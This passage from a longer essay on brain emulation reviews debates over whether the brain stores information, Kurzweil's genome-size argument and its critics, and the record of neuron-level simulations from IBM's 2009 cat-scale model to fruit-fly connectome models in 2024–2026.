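Most neuroscientists think that the brain stores what it learns mainly by changing its synapses. In 1973 Tim Bliss and Terje Lømo reported that in rabbits, bursts of electrical stimulation in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, strengthened the synapses there for hours, an effect called long-term potentiation. Eric Kandel's experiments on sea slugs connected such changes to molecules. A short-lived memory depends on chemical changes to proteins already at the synapse, while a lasting one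 requires the neuron to switch on genes, make new proteins and grow new connections.

In 2014 Roberto Malinow's group at the University of California, San Diego, taught rats to fear the stimulation of one pathway in the brain by pairing it with a shock. When the researchers weakened the synapses in that pathway, the rats stopped showing fear, and when they strengthened them again, the fear came back. A wiring diagram that showed only which neurons connect would therefore leave out something the rats had learned. A simulation also needs the strength of each connection, and perhaps the molecules that maintain it. Individual proteins last only days or weeks, and researchers still disagree about how a memory can outlast them by decades.

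The psychologist Robert Epstein rejected the whole idea that the brain stores things. In *The empty brain*, a 2016 essay for the magazine Aeon, he wrote that scientists will never find a copy of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony in a brain, or copies of words, pictures or grammatical rules. Belshaw's *Your brain is not a computer* reproduced a passage in which Epstein considered someone who learns a song. Epstein argued that the brain "has simply changed in an orderly way", so that the person can now sing the song under certain conditions without having stored or retrieved it.

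Epstein's main demonstration was a classroom exercise. He asked a student to draw a dollar bill from memory, then to draw one while looking at a real bill. She had seen dollar bills thousands of times, but the first drawing was far poorer. This is good evidence that her brain held no complete picture of a bill. But someone who had never seen a dollar could not have drawn even that, so her experience must have left some lasting change that let her draw a portrait and a number in about the right places.

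The main reply to Epstein is that such a change is what scientists mean by a stored memory. Nautilus' *Yes, Your Brain Does Process Information* (2016) traced the dispute to confusion over the word "information", and added that genomes, immune systems and brains all seem to process it. In the technical sense, one thing holds information about another if knowing its state reduces uncertainty about the other. An orderly change that makes a person sing one song and not another meets that definition. Computers can also store things without keeping literal copies. A compressed recording of the symphony contains numbers from which a program rebuilds the sound, and a trained neural network has no separate place for each thing it has learned.

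Epstein's argument also misses much of Kurzweil's position. Kurzweil had written in 2012 that the brain contains no images, videos or sound recordings, only sequences of patterns. If learning a song changes the brain physically, a simulation that included the change should be able to sing. Epstein expected this to fail because he thought a snapshot of every neuron would be meaningless outside the body that produced it. Like Dreyfus's argument about the body, this is a reason to give the simulation a suitable body, but it does not show that the simulation would forget the song.

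The psychologist Gary Marcus had defended the comparison with computers a year earlier in the New York Times article *Face It, Your Brain Is a Computer*. He granted that nobody knew whether brains are analog, digital or a mixture, but argued that even the amygdala, which helps to regulate emotion, transmits signals, integrates information and turns inputs into outputs, much as computers do. Epstein later proposed that the brain is a transducer, a device that converts one kind of signal into another, as a microphone does. The American Institute for Behavioral Research and Technology, where he works, presents this as a testable theory.

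### A million lines of code

Kurzweil thought that the brain's design had to be simpler than his critics supposed, because the genome is too small to hold a complicated one. He explained the sum at a conference, the Singularity Summit, in August 2010:

1. The human genome has 3 billion base pairs, the "letters" of DNA. Each is one of four possibilities, or 2 bits, which makes 6 billion bits. That is 750 million bytes, and Kurzweil said about 800 million.
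2. Much of the genome repeats itself, so it compresses to about 50 million bytes.
3. About half of this describes the brain, which leaves 25 million bytes.
4. At 25 bytes a line, 25 million bytes is a million lines of code.

The second step is the weakest. In 2002 Kurzweil had put the compressed genome at 24 million bytes, less than half the new figure. He called the compression lossless, meaning that it discards nothing, but programs written for DNA shrink the human genome by only about a fifth. A figure near 50 million bytes is easier to defend by counting only the part of the sequence that evolution seems to have preserved, about a tenth. The conclusion hardly depends on the exact figure, because even the uncompressed genome is more than half a million times too small to list the brain's connections one by one. Listing 10¹⁴ connections, at about 37 bits to identify each target among 100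 billion neurons, would take some 460 trillion bytes.

After reading a press report of the talk, PZ Myers, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, Morris, wrote *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, in which he called the premise that the genome contains the brain's design "utterly false". The genome holds molecular tools and rules for when cells should use them, and a brain forms as billions of cells respond to one another and to their surroundings. Myers wrote that "the genome is not the program; it's the data", and that the program is the whole course of development.

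One of Myers's examples was RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that is active in the brain. It affects how cells multiply, but only through its interactions with several other proteins. Biologists learned this by altering one protein and measuring the others, because they could not work it out from the protein's sequence. Myers predicted that by 2020 nobody would be able to enter an unknown protein's sequence into a computer and get back a complete description of its functions, and he was right. AlphaFold could predict the shapes of many proteins by then, but biologists cannot tell everything a protein does in a living cell from its shape.

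Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to figure out how the brain works from the genome. He expected researchers to do it by studying the brain itself, and by 2030, not 2020 as the press had reported. He had used the genome only to set a limit on how much information the brain can contain before it interacts with its environment. He also wrote that the brain is repetitive, with the cerebellum repeating a module of four types of neurons about ten billion times and the cortex repeating a more complicated module about a billion times.

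In Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity*, the neurologist Steven Novella agreed more with Myers than with Kurzweil. He objected that no brain exists "prior to" its environment. The visual cortex needs visual stimulation to organise itself, and the language areas need exposure to language, so development keeps adding information that is not in the genome. He also argued that describing one module and adding "repeat a billion times" does not describe the cortex, because each copy has its own connections to the rest of the brain and the body.

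Kurzweil's argument holds up better as a bound than Myers allowed. The genome's instructions remain small even though development can turn them into a very intricate brain. Anything else in a newborn's brain has to come from the cell that carries the genome, the surroundings, chance or the laws of physics. Kurzweil had already said that the genome sets up partly random wiring, which learning then organises. If a machine can learn in a similar way, its designers do not have to specify trillions of connections.

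The bound does not give the length of a computer program, though. A bread recipe fits on a card because it does not have to explain how yeast makes dough rise or how an oven bakes it. A program that simulated the loaf from the recipe would also need a model of yeast. Similarly, the genome can be short because it operates inside a cell and does not have to describe the chemistry there. A programmer would have to simulate that chemistry or find a simpler procedure with the same result, and the genome's size does not show how long that procedure would be.

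A short program can be hard to find. Software companies had already written much longer ones, but they had no specification for a program that would reproduce the brain's abilities.

### The complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves questioned whether neuroscience could meet Kurzweil's schedule. Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, had founded a large institute for brain research. He and Greaves agreed with Kurzweil that faster hardware would not be enough, but they thought the missing software required a deep scientific understanding of cognition, and that progress towards that understanding would not speed up as computers had. The more researchers learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. Allen and Greaves called this the complexity brake.

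AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* reconstructs the essay as an argument about three ways to get the software by 2045. Scientists might come to understand the brain, but their progress is irregular and depends on unpredictable discoveries, such as long-term potentiation. They might duplicate a brain from scans, but would still need to know how its parts behave. Or AI researchers might build something equivalent from scratch, though the field seemed far from doing so. On the second route, Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* reported that Allen and Greaves compared the brain to a bird, whose flight could not be simulated from a complete diagram of its anatomy alone.

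Increasing difficulty could cancel an exponential trend in research. Suppose that better instruments double the amount of research done each year. If every step towards understanding the brain takes the same amount of work, the number of steps completed each year also doubles. If each step takes twice as much work as the last, researchers complete only about one step a year. Novella suggested, as an illustration, that each small improvement might be ten times as hard as the last, which would mean one step every 3.3 years. He contrasted this with the genome, whose last tenth was as easy to sequence as its first.

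Within days, Kurzweil (2011) replied in *Kurzweil responds* that Allen seemed not to have read *The Singularity Is Near*, since he cited only an essay from 2001. He argued that the complexity brake confused the detail of the brain's parts with the complexity of the whole. To reproduce a pancreas, an engineer learns what one insulin-producing cell does, reduces it to a simple rule and applies the rule to all such cells, without modelling every part of each one. Kurzweil thought the brain's repeated modules allowed the same shortcut, and he used the genome argument against the suggestion that every circuit might be unique.

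The pancreas is an easy case because its insulin-producing cells all do nearly the same job and their outputs add up. But neurons of one type can do quite different jobs depending on their connections, which was Novella's objection to the repeated module. Still, Kurzweil was right that researchers do not have to understand every circuit separately if a single learning rule produces many of them.

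Kurzweil also denied that software was standing still. According to the mathematician Martin Grötschel, a planning problem that would have taken a computer 82 years to solve in 1988 took about one minute in 2003, a 43-million-fold gain. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. This implies that the algorithms doubled in efficiency about once a year, far faster than the six-year doubling Kurzweil had estimated in 2001 for programmers' productivity. But programmers in 1988 already had a method that would eventually solve the planning problem, whereas they had no method for producing human-level intelligence that better algorithms could speed up.

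Others rejected the assumption that copying a brain requires understanding it. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argued that scanning lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* gives reason for caution about this approach. Researchers have mapped all 302 of its neurons and their roughly 7,000 connections. Yet Christof Koch, then head of the brain research institute that Allen founded, said in the Allen Institute's *5 unsolved mysteries about the brain* (2019), "We don't even understand the brain of a worm". The map shows which neurons connect, but leaves out much about how strongly and in what way they affect one another.

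AI Impacts concluded that Allen's essay gave too little support for its central claims to be evaluated, almost the same criticism it had made of Kurzweil. The criticism applies especially to the third route, in which AI researchers find their own methods, because slower progress in neuroscience would not necessarily slow them down.

### What it would take for the brain not to be computable

Allen and Greaves thought the software would come late, but Miguel Nicolelis, a neuroscientist at Duke University, thought it would never come. The Genetic Literacy Project's *The brain is not computable* (2013) quotes him as saying, "The brain is not computable and no engineering can reproduce it." He called the Singularity "a bunch of hot air" and expected people to absorb machines into themselves instead.

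A process is computable if some program can work out its results, to any accuracy required, in a finite number of steps. Some well-defined problems are not. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. For Nicolelis to be right, three things would have to be true:

1. Something in the brain follows laws that no program can approximate well enough.
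2. That process affects what a person perceives, remembers or does, and is more than background noise.
3. No device that people could build would be able to use the same process.

The first two would rule out a simulation on an ordinary computer. The claim that "no engineering" could succeed also requires the third, which is hard to defend because brains grow from ordinary matter. Even Searle had allowed that an artificial brain with a different chemistry might work.

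Nicolelis compared the brain to the stock market, which nobody can predict because of the countless interactions within it. But a computer can simulate a system without being able to predict it. Forecasters cannot say whether it will rain on a given day next year, because tiny errors in today's measurements grow until the forecast is useless, yet their programs produce realistic weather. A simulated brain would likewise begin to behave differently from the person it copied, just as two copies of the same brain made of living tissue would begin to differ from each other. The simulation would only need to keep behaving as a person might.

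He later developed a fuller case with the mathematician Ronald Cicurel. Singularity Weblog's *Miguel Nicolelis and Ronald Cicurel* outlines their relativistic brain theory and mentions 23 predictions by which others could refute it. In this theory, spikes interact with the brain's electromagnetic fields. Nicolelis and Cicurel held that a digital machine could not capture these fields because they vary continuously. Kurzweil had answered this kind of objection years before. *Responses to contrarianism in AI (luddites, pessimists, and victims of negativity bias)* reprints his statement that digital computation can simulate analog processes "to any desired level of accuracy". Engineers routinely simulate electromagnetic fields in this way when they design aerials.

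Nicolelis and Cicurel also appealed to "Gödelian" information, named after Kurt Gödel, who proved that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Some philosophers infer that human mathematicians must be more than programs because they can see that such statements are true. The inference works only if the mathematicians can also be sure that their own reasoning is consistent, and people's reasoning often is not. Nicolelis might still be right, but he would have to identify a non-computable process in the brain and show that it affects behaviour, which nobody has done. In his own research on brain-machine interfaces, computers turn recordings from monkeys' neurons into the movements of a robot arm, so programs can calculate at least part of what neurons signal.

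### One pattern recogniser, 300 million times

In *How to Create a Mind*, published in November 2012, Kurzweil proposed what the software of intelligence was, as well as where it would come from. His proposal, the pattern recognition theory of mind, concerns the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the mammalian brain, which in humans handles most of language and planning. Kurzweil held that it consists of about 300 million pattern recognisers, each a group of about 100 neurons, and that they all work in basically the same way.

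The recognisers form a hierarchy. When someone reads a word, those at the bottom respond to strokes, such as a vertical line or a curve. They send their outputs to recognisers for letters, which send theirs to recognisers for whole words. Signals also travel downwards. If a smudge hides one letter but the others strongly suggest a word, the word recogniser makes the expected letter's recogniser easier to trigger. Kurzweil thought that higher levels handle ideas in the same way, even abstract ones such as irony or beauty. As evidence that memories are ordered sequences, he pointed out that people can recite the alphabet easily but struggle to say it backwards.

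If this is right, the task is much smaller than the one Kurzweil had set in 2005. Within the neocortex at least, researchers would need to model one general module and a rule for connecting its copies, rather than several hundred regions by different methods. Kurzweil had already expected this from the genome argument. The software would be easier to write, but more would depend on educating the system, because an untrained hierarchy could do no more than a newborn baby.

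The excerpt by Kurzweil (2013), in *How to Make a Mind*, describes that education. A hierarchy can learn only one or two levels at a time, so he would start with networks already trained on speech, printed characters and the structure of language. The system would then read billions of web pages again and again, and gain a new level of concepts with each reading. He would add several things that people lack or do badly:

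- A module that constantly checks the system's ideas against one another and looks for ways to resolve contradictions.
- Another that searches unrelated fields for answers to open questions.
- A way to work through many lists at once, where he thought people could manage only about four.
- Exact knowledge and calculation, as in Wolfram|Alpha, a program that computes answers from data that its staff have checked.

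Kurzweil favoured hidden Markov models, which he knew from speech recognition, for building the hierarchy itself. Such a model infers a hidden sequence from an observed one, such as the words someone meant from the sounds, using the probability that each item follows another. Genetic algorithms, which repeatedly vary a design and keep the best versions, would tune the settings. He was unimpressed by neural networks.

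Marcus reviewed the book for The New Yorker and thought that only the theory's name was new. The theory resembled the neocognitron, a layered model of vision from 1980, and even more closely the hierarchical temporal memory of Jeff Hawkins, an engineer who had founded a company to study the neocortex. Marcus's more serious objection was that Kurzweil had not shown the theory working in a computer model. Programmers had already built a series of similar systems, which had often performed poorly. The computer scientist Simson Garfinkel summed up Kurzweil's recipe as "build something that can learn, then give it stuff to learn" and expected the brain to use far more than one algorithm.

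The lack of novelty weakens only Kurzweil's claim to have revealed a secret, since an old idea can still be correct. The lack of a working model matters much more, because readers could not tell from the book whether the module it described would learn to follow a story or would stop at recognising letters. The failures Marcus cited were weaker evidence than they seemed, because the systems ran on far less processing power than Kurzweil thought necessary, and a method that fails on a small machine may work on a large one. Layered networks descended from the neocognitron began to win image-recognition contests in the year the book came out, although they belonged to the family of methods that Kurzweil had passed over.

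## 2005 to 2026: What simulated neurons have and have not done

Researchers can test Kurzweil's claim in practice with neuron-level simulations, because they can build one without first explaining how a brain region works. A simulation with random wiring tests only whether processing power is enough. The more of a real brain's organisation a simulation includes, the more it also tests whether organisation provides what processing power alone does not.

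### IBM's cat-scale simulation

In November 2009 a team at IBM announced a simulation with more neurons and synapses than a cat's cortex. *Archives for 2009*, a collection of posts from the website of the team's leader, Modha (2009), lists 1.62 billion neurons and 8.61 trillion synapses for the largest version. The simulation ran on a Blue Gene supercomputer with 147,456 processors and 144 terabytes of memory, usually 100 to 1,000 times slower than real time.

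Each simulated neuron was a single point that added up its inputs and fired when the total was large enough. The wiring followed statistics from studies of cat cortex, not the brain of any particular cat. When the team fed in the IBM logo, activity spread through the layers in a wave, much as it does in real tissue. The network also switched between active and quiet periods, as a sleeping brain does. Modha pointed out that the network was not learning the logo and that the cat-scale simulation "does not chase the rat". He wrote that neuroscience could not yet provide "a recipe of how to wire up a cognitive system".

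Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne who led the rival Blue Brain project, wrote to IBM's chief technology officer and called the announcement a hoax. The Kurzweil Library's *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as ‘Hoax’ by Rival Scientist* (2009) quotes his complaint that "point neurons" leave out a neuron's branches and the details of the channels that carry charge across its membrane. Modha had already conceded that the model was functionally less powerful than a cat's brain. He told every journalist who interviewed him that it was cat-scale and not a cat brain, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009).

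The label was still misleading. The New Atlantis pointed out that IBM could have simplified each neuron further and used the spare capacity to simulate more of them, making the simulation "ape-scale" or "human-scale" but no cleverer. A physicist replied in the comments that neurons are so noisy that the finest biological details cannot affect what a brain does. He may be right, but nobody can tell which details matter from a model that does nothing recognisable.

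Sejnowski made a more useful criticism in Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* Neither IBM's model nor Markram's had senses or muscles, and both lacked the cerebellum and the spinal cord. Their activity looked more like sleep or epilepsy than like cat behavior. The lack of senses and muscles also limits what the simulation's failure to behave like a cat can prove, since a living cat's cortex would not chase a rat without eyes or limbs either.

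Brain-like waves are weak evidence too, because many networks produce them. *Generative Models of Brain Dynamics* describes an earlier model of the whole human cortex by Eugene Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman. The model produced alpha, beta and delta waves using simplified neurons and a local circuit based on that of cats. Small changes in its starting conditions drastically altered its later activity.

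IBM's figures allow an estimate of the processing power such a simulation needs. A model 4.5 per cent the size of the human cortex ran at 1/83 of real time on a machine capable of 0.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Scaling up in proportion gives 0.5 × 10¹⁵ × 83 ÷ 0.045, or about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, for a human cortex in real time. That is a hundred times Kurzweil's 10¹⁶, and it agrees with the 2008 estimate by Sandberg and Bostrom for simplified spiking neurons. Modha expected a supercomputer to reach that speed in 2019, but the first to pass 10¹⁸ on the standard test did so in 2022.

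### As many neurons as a human brain

By late 2012 IBM was simulating 530 billion neurons, several times the roughly 86 billion in a human brain. The simulation ran 1,500 times slower than real time on a computer that drew 8 megawatts, according to Popular Science (2013), whereas the brain uses about 20 watts.

The following year a Japanese and German team used the K computer in Kobe to simulate 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses. RIKEN's *Largest neuronal network simulation achieved using K computer* (2013) reports that 82,944 processors took 40 minutes to compute one second of activity. The programmers connected the neurons at random because they were testing the software and the machine, and did not expect to learn anything about the brain. They allowed 24 bytes of memory for each synapse between excitatory neurons, while Moravec had guessed one.

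The K computer performed about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, so by Kurzweil's estimate it had the processing power of a human brain. It simulated a network 1 per cent the size of a brain's and ran 2,400 times slower than real time. At that rate, simulating a whole brain in real time would take 240,000 such machines, or more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. That figure overstates the arithmetic involved, because such simulations spend much of their time moving spikes and synaptic data between processors. Kurzweil's estimate was for functional equivalents of brain regions, and the run shows how much more computing power a neuron-level simulation can require.

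In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai published the Digital Brain, a simulation with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. It used 14,012 graphics processors and ran about 65 to 120 times slower than real time, depending on how fast the neurons fired. The team based the large-scale connections on brain scans, which cannot show individual synapses. They adjusted the model's settings until its activity resembled blood-flow signals from a person lying in a scanner. The model also reproduced some of the signals from a simple visual task. A good match after so much adjustment is not strong evidence that the model works as the brain does, and nobody reported that it could hold a conversation or solve a problem.

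The Allen Institute and Japan's University of Electro-Communications described a more detailed model in November 2025, with neurons that have branches, unlike the point neurons in IBM's model. It represents the whole cortex of a mouse with about 9 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. So far it has mainly shown that a simulation of this size can run, taking about 32 seconds on the supercomputer Fugaku to compute one second of activity. Most regions receive no realistic sensory input, and the synapses do not change with experience.

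### A third of a cubic millimetre of rat

Markram's Blue Brain project had begun in 2005 and used its computing power to simulate each neuron in detail instead of simulating more neurons. In 2009 he told a TED conference that a human brain could be built in ten years. The NESS's *Artificial Brain in 10 Years?* (2009) estimated the hardware this would need. Blue Brain was then simulating about 10,000 neurons on a machine with 10,000 processors, and each neuron needed the power of a laptop. A brain of 100 billion neurons would take 10 million such supercomputers. If computing power doubled every 18 months, a single machine would be that powerful in 36 years. According to the article, hardware would probably be the greatest obstacle.

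Six years later, *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, 2015) described a model of 0.29 cubic millimetres of cortex from a two-week-old rat. The model contained about 31,000 neurons with 8 million connections and 37 million synapses. The researchers had recorded from more than 14,000 neurons in slices of tissue and traced the full shapes of 1,009. Nobody had mapped the wiring, so they placed copies of the traced neurons in a virtual block and used rules to work out where the branches would form synapses. They also used rules to fill in properties they had not measured.

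To imitate the touch of a whisker, researchers sent a single pulse down 60 simulated fibres from the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses. Most neurons that responded did so within 10 to 20 milliseconds, with inhibitory cells responding first, as in an experiment on living rats. Fewer simulated neurons than real ones reduced their firing. The comparison was loose because the experiment used adult rats and the brain region that serves the whiskers, whereas the model represented a young rat's hind-limb region.

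Markram and colleagues wrote that the simulations reproduced such results "without parameter tuning", meaning that they did not refit the neurons for each experiment. They did have to choose the conditions, including the concentration of calcium around the cells. At one concentration, groups of three neurons repeated a precise firing sequence seen in living rats, and at a lower concentration the sequence disappeared. The simulations are still good evidence that rules can replace some missing measurements, at least for how a small piece of tissue responds. But the model had no task to perform, and the critic in Inference wrote that experts widely regarded Blue Brain as revealing little or nothing about how the brain causes behaviour.

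The work continued with a larger model, which covers eight subregions of rat cortex with 4.2 million neurons and about 13 billion synapses. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* (Isbister, Ecker and colleagues, eLife, January 2026) describes it in two parts. The team again tested the model against laboratory experiments on tissue and on the spread of signals between neighbouring areas.

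Blue Brain also inspired the Human Brain Project, which the European Union launched in 2013. Markram was one of its leaders, and one of its aims was to simulate a human brain. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project's direction and management, and Markram lost his leading role the following year. By the time the project ended in September 2023, it had cost about €600 million. It produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, a shared computing platform called EBRAINS and two kinds of computer built from artificial neurons. Its researchers also modelled individual patients' brains to help surgeons locate the source of epileptic seizures, but these models represent each brain region with a few equations and contain no individual neurons. The project did not simulate a human brain, but this is a poor test of whether doing so is possible, because the project's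 leadership and aims changed.

### Spaun, a small model with something to do

In *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain* (2012), Eliasmith and his colleagues at the University of Waterloo in Canada instead started with tasks and built a network that could perform them. Their model, Spaun, had only 2.5 million neurons, about 1/650 as many as IBM's. Its input is images of 28 by 28 pixels, and it produces its answers by drawing with a simulated arm that has weight and inertia.

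Spaun performs eight tasks, in any order, without anyone changing the program between them. It can copy a handwritten digit, recognise one, count, and learn which of three choices brings the most reward. It can also remember a list, answer questions about the list, and complete two kinds of pattern. In the memory task, the network compresses the image of each digit into a pattern of firing, combines that with a second pattern for the digit's position, and adds the result to what it already holds in memory. The simulated basal ganglia, which help the brain select actions, then redirect signals between regions so that the network can recover the list and draw it.

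Spaun's scores were close to people's. It identified 94 per cent of handwritten digits it had not seen before, compared with about 98 per cent for humans. On problems like the simplest ones in a standard intelligence test, it scored 88 per cent after an adjustment to make the scores comparable, while people score 89. It remembered the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, as people do, and 17 of 22 human averages fell within the model's range of error.

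Eliasmith acknowledged that Spaun cannot learn a completely new task or move its eyes, and that almost everything it perceives or thinks about is a digit from 0 to 9. Its connections change only in the reward task. A commenter on The Brains Blog objected that the model had no biologically plausible way to set its connection strengths. According to Eliasmith's paper, a realistic learning rule could find them, but the team calculated them by a faster method. Spaun's layout follows the brain's anatomy, but its designers decided what each part should compute. It is therefore closer to Kurzweil's functional equivalent than to a copy, and its software of intelligence came from a theory about how brains represent things.

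| Model | Neurons | Connections | Time to compute one second | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, cat-scale, 2009 | 1.6 billion | 8.6 trillion | 83 to 1,000 seconds | Waves and sleep-like rhythms |
| Spaun, 2012 | 2.5 million | 20 billion in a later version with 6 million neurons | 2.5 hours | Eight tasks with digits |
| K computer, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | 40 minutes | Activity in a random network |
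| Blue Brain, 2015 | 31,000 | 37 million synapses | Slower than real time | Tissue responses |
| Digital Brain, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 65 to 120 seconds | Activity matched to brain scans |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | 32 seconds | Activity across regions |

Only one model in the table has a range of behaviours, and it is one of the smallest. Eliasmith argued in *How to build large, multi-scale, functional brain models* (2014) that the larger models are hard to compare with most of what scientists know about the brain because they do not perceive, remember or act.

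Faster computing did not add to Spaun's abilities either. The original took about two and a half hours to simulate one second, according to Gizmodo. *Automatic Optimization of the Computation Graph in the Nengo Neural Network Simulator* reports later tests of a version with almost 4 million neurons. Better software and a graphics processor cut the simulation time from 8,926 seconds to 66, making the model 135 times faster, but it still had the same eight tasks.

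### Forty years with a map of the worm

The roundworm *C. elegans* shows the difference between processing power and organisation more clearly than any supercomputer run. An ordinary computer has more than enough power to run a detailed model of its 302 neurons, and biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986. The lack of a working simulation so long afterwards suggests that neurons, connections and processing power are not enough.

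OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has simulated a worm's body that crawls through fluid when programmers supply a suitable rhythm to its muscles. Getting the simulated neurons to produce the right signals in every situation has been much harder, partly because the map of the worm's neural connections leaves out the strength and effect of each synapse. Many of the worm's neurons also respond in a graded way instead of firing all-or-nothing spikes, so programmers cannot reuse the standard model neuron unchanged.

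In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and their colleagues at Princeton University activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time with light and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often did not travel as expected from the wiring map. Some went between neurons with no direct connection, carried by small proteins called neuropeptides that drift from cell to cell, and some of these signals arrived in under a second. The measured responses predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than models based on its anatomy did.

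Thomas Ray had warned in his reply to Kurzweil that some of a brain's chemical signals do not follow its wiring, and he was right about the worm. But the Princeton team also showed that once researchers have measured one neuron's effect on another, a program can include that effect whether or not a synapse carries it.

In a model published in December 2024, a Chinese team simulated 136 of a worm's 302 neurons in some detail and connected them to a soft body in a virtual liquid. The simulated worm zigzagged towards food as real worms do. The wiring diagram determined which neurons could influence each other, but the researchers had to fit the strengths of the connections to recordings of activity from living worms and train the link from the neurons to the muscles. The result is encouraging for one behaviour, and it required much more than the 1986 wiring diagram.

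### What the fly's wiring predicts

In its 2009 explanation of the dispute over the cat simulation, IEEE Spectrum noted that nobody had managed to simulate even a fruit fly reacting to a drink of sugar water, but by 2024 someone had done it.

In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium, a collaboration of hundreds of scientists and volunteers, published a complete map of an adult female fruit fly's brain. It has 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and his colleagues used an earlier version of the map, with more than 125,000 neurons, to build a model that works in four steps:

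1. Each neuron has a voltage that leaks back towards a resting level.
2. When one neuron fires, it changes the voltage of every neuron it connects to, in proportion to the number of synapses between them.
3. The change is upwards or downwards depending on the neurotransmitter, which another program had predicted from the microscope images.
4. A neuron whose voltage crosses a threshold fires and resets.

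The modellers gave all the neurons the same electrical properties, taken from earlier studies. They adjusted only one setting, the strength per synapse, so that activating the sugar-sensing neurons produced a reasonable response in a motor neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube.

The motor neuron's response to sugar is therefore partly built into the model, but the other results were predictions. The model identified which intermediate neurons respond to sugar and which ones the fly needs to start feeding, and the team confirmed many of these predictions by switching neurons on or off in living flies. It also correctly predicted that bitter tastes would suppress the response. With the same settings, it identified the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae when something touches them. About nine in ten of the predictions the researchers could check were correct.

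This is the best evidence so far that a wiring diagram contains much of the software for a behaviour. But these behaviours are close to reflexes, with only a few steps between the senses and the muscles. The model also leaves out neuropeptides and has no spontaneous activity, so it cannot simulate hunger. A real fly that has just eaten may ignore sugar that it would drink an hour later.

Janne Lappalainen, Srinivas Turaga and their colleagues built a different model from the connections among 64 types of neuron that the fly uses to see motion. They did not know how strong the synapses were or how quickly each type of neuron responded, so they treated these as unknowns and used deep learning to train the network to detect motion in films. The simulated neurons then behaved like the real ones in 26 earlier studies, even though nobody had trained them on recordings from flies. The researchers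 needed to know what the circuit was for as well as how it was wired. Watts had relied on the same kind of knowledge for hearing, but it is missing for most of a human brain.

Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar explained in 2025 why a wiring map can be too little to predict how a network behaves. They built pairs of artificial networks with identical connections but different properties in the individual neurons, and the two often behaved quite differently. Recordings from a small fraction of the neurons in one network were usually enough to correct the other so that it behaved the same way. If real brains are similar, researchers will need recordings as well as maps, but they will not have to record every neuron. The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025, which updates the study by Sandberg and Bostrom, also lists recording as a requirement separate from mapping and computing.

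The 2024 map covered only the brain, but a fly controls its legs and wings from a nerve cord further down. Two teams released maps of the brain and cord together in 2025. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company working on brain emulation, showed the simulated fly brain steering a simulated body that walked, groomed and fed. A few of the brain's output neurons set the speed and direction. The leg movements came from separate programs that others had written or trained for the virtual body, not from the wiring. The brain model chose between behaviours, but most of the skill in performing them came from outside it.

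### A cubic millimetre of mouse and one of human

In April 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. Before mapping it, the scientists had recorded the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched films. By comparing the recordings with the map, they found that neurons that respond to similar things tend to connect to each other.

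In a companion study, researchers trained an artificial neural network on recordings from several mice until it could predict how neurons would respond to films it had not seen. They can test ideas on this "digital twin" far faster than on an animal. The network is a functional equivalent of part of a mouse's vision, but because it learned from activity rather than from the map, it provides little evidence about whether the wiring alone would have given the same answers. No one has yet built a working simulation of the cubic millimetre from its own map.

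In 2024, a team from Harvard University and Google described a similar piece of human cortex, which produced 1.4 million gigabytes of images. A whole human brain has more than a million times the volume of that piece. By Kurzweil's trend, scanners outside the skull would be able to image single neurons around 2025, but all the maps described here come from dead tissue that technicians cut into very thin slices and photographed with electron microscopes. Doing this for a whole human brain would be an enormous job even if every step were automatic.

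### Perception, memory and judgement

Simulated neurons have had the most success with perception. The fly models predict how real neurons respond to taste and motion, and Spaun reads digits from an image. In each case the input is simple and the researchers knew the correct response. Nobody has shown a neuron-level simulation recognising a friend in a crowd or interpreting an unfamiliar room. But performance has improved wherever scientists could measure the missing properties or train the network to supply them, and no experiment has found a stage of perception where these methods stop working.

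Simulations have reproduced memory best over a few seconds. Spaun holds a short list and forgets it the way people do, and its connections change as it learns which choice is rewarded. The IBM and K computer simulations had synapses that could change, but nobody trained them on a task. The critical test for Kurzweil's plan of copying a person would be to map the brain of a trained animal and find that the simulation could do what the animal had learned without being trained itself. No one has done this, even with a worm. The size of a synapse in a microscope image partly indicates its strength, so a map may record more than which neurons connect, but researchers do not know how much of a memory they could recover from it.

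Simulations of neurons have produced almost no results on judgement. The simulated fly weighs sweet against bitter by adding up excitation and inhibition. Spaun switches tasks when it sees a code for the next one, so it never has to decide what a situation calls for, the ability Dreyfus thought machines would lack. Researchers have never given the models with the most neurons any decision to make, so those models provide no evidence for or against Dreyfus's view of judgement.

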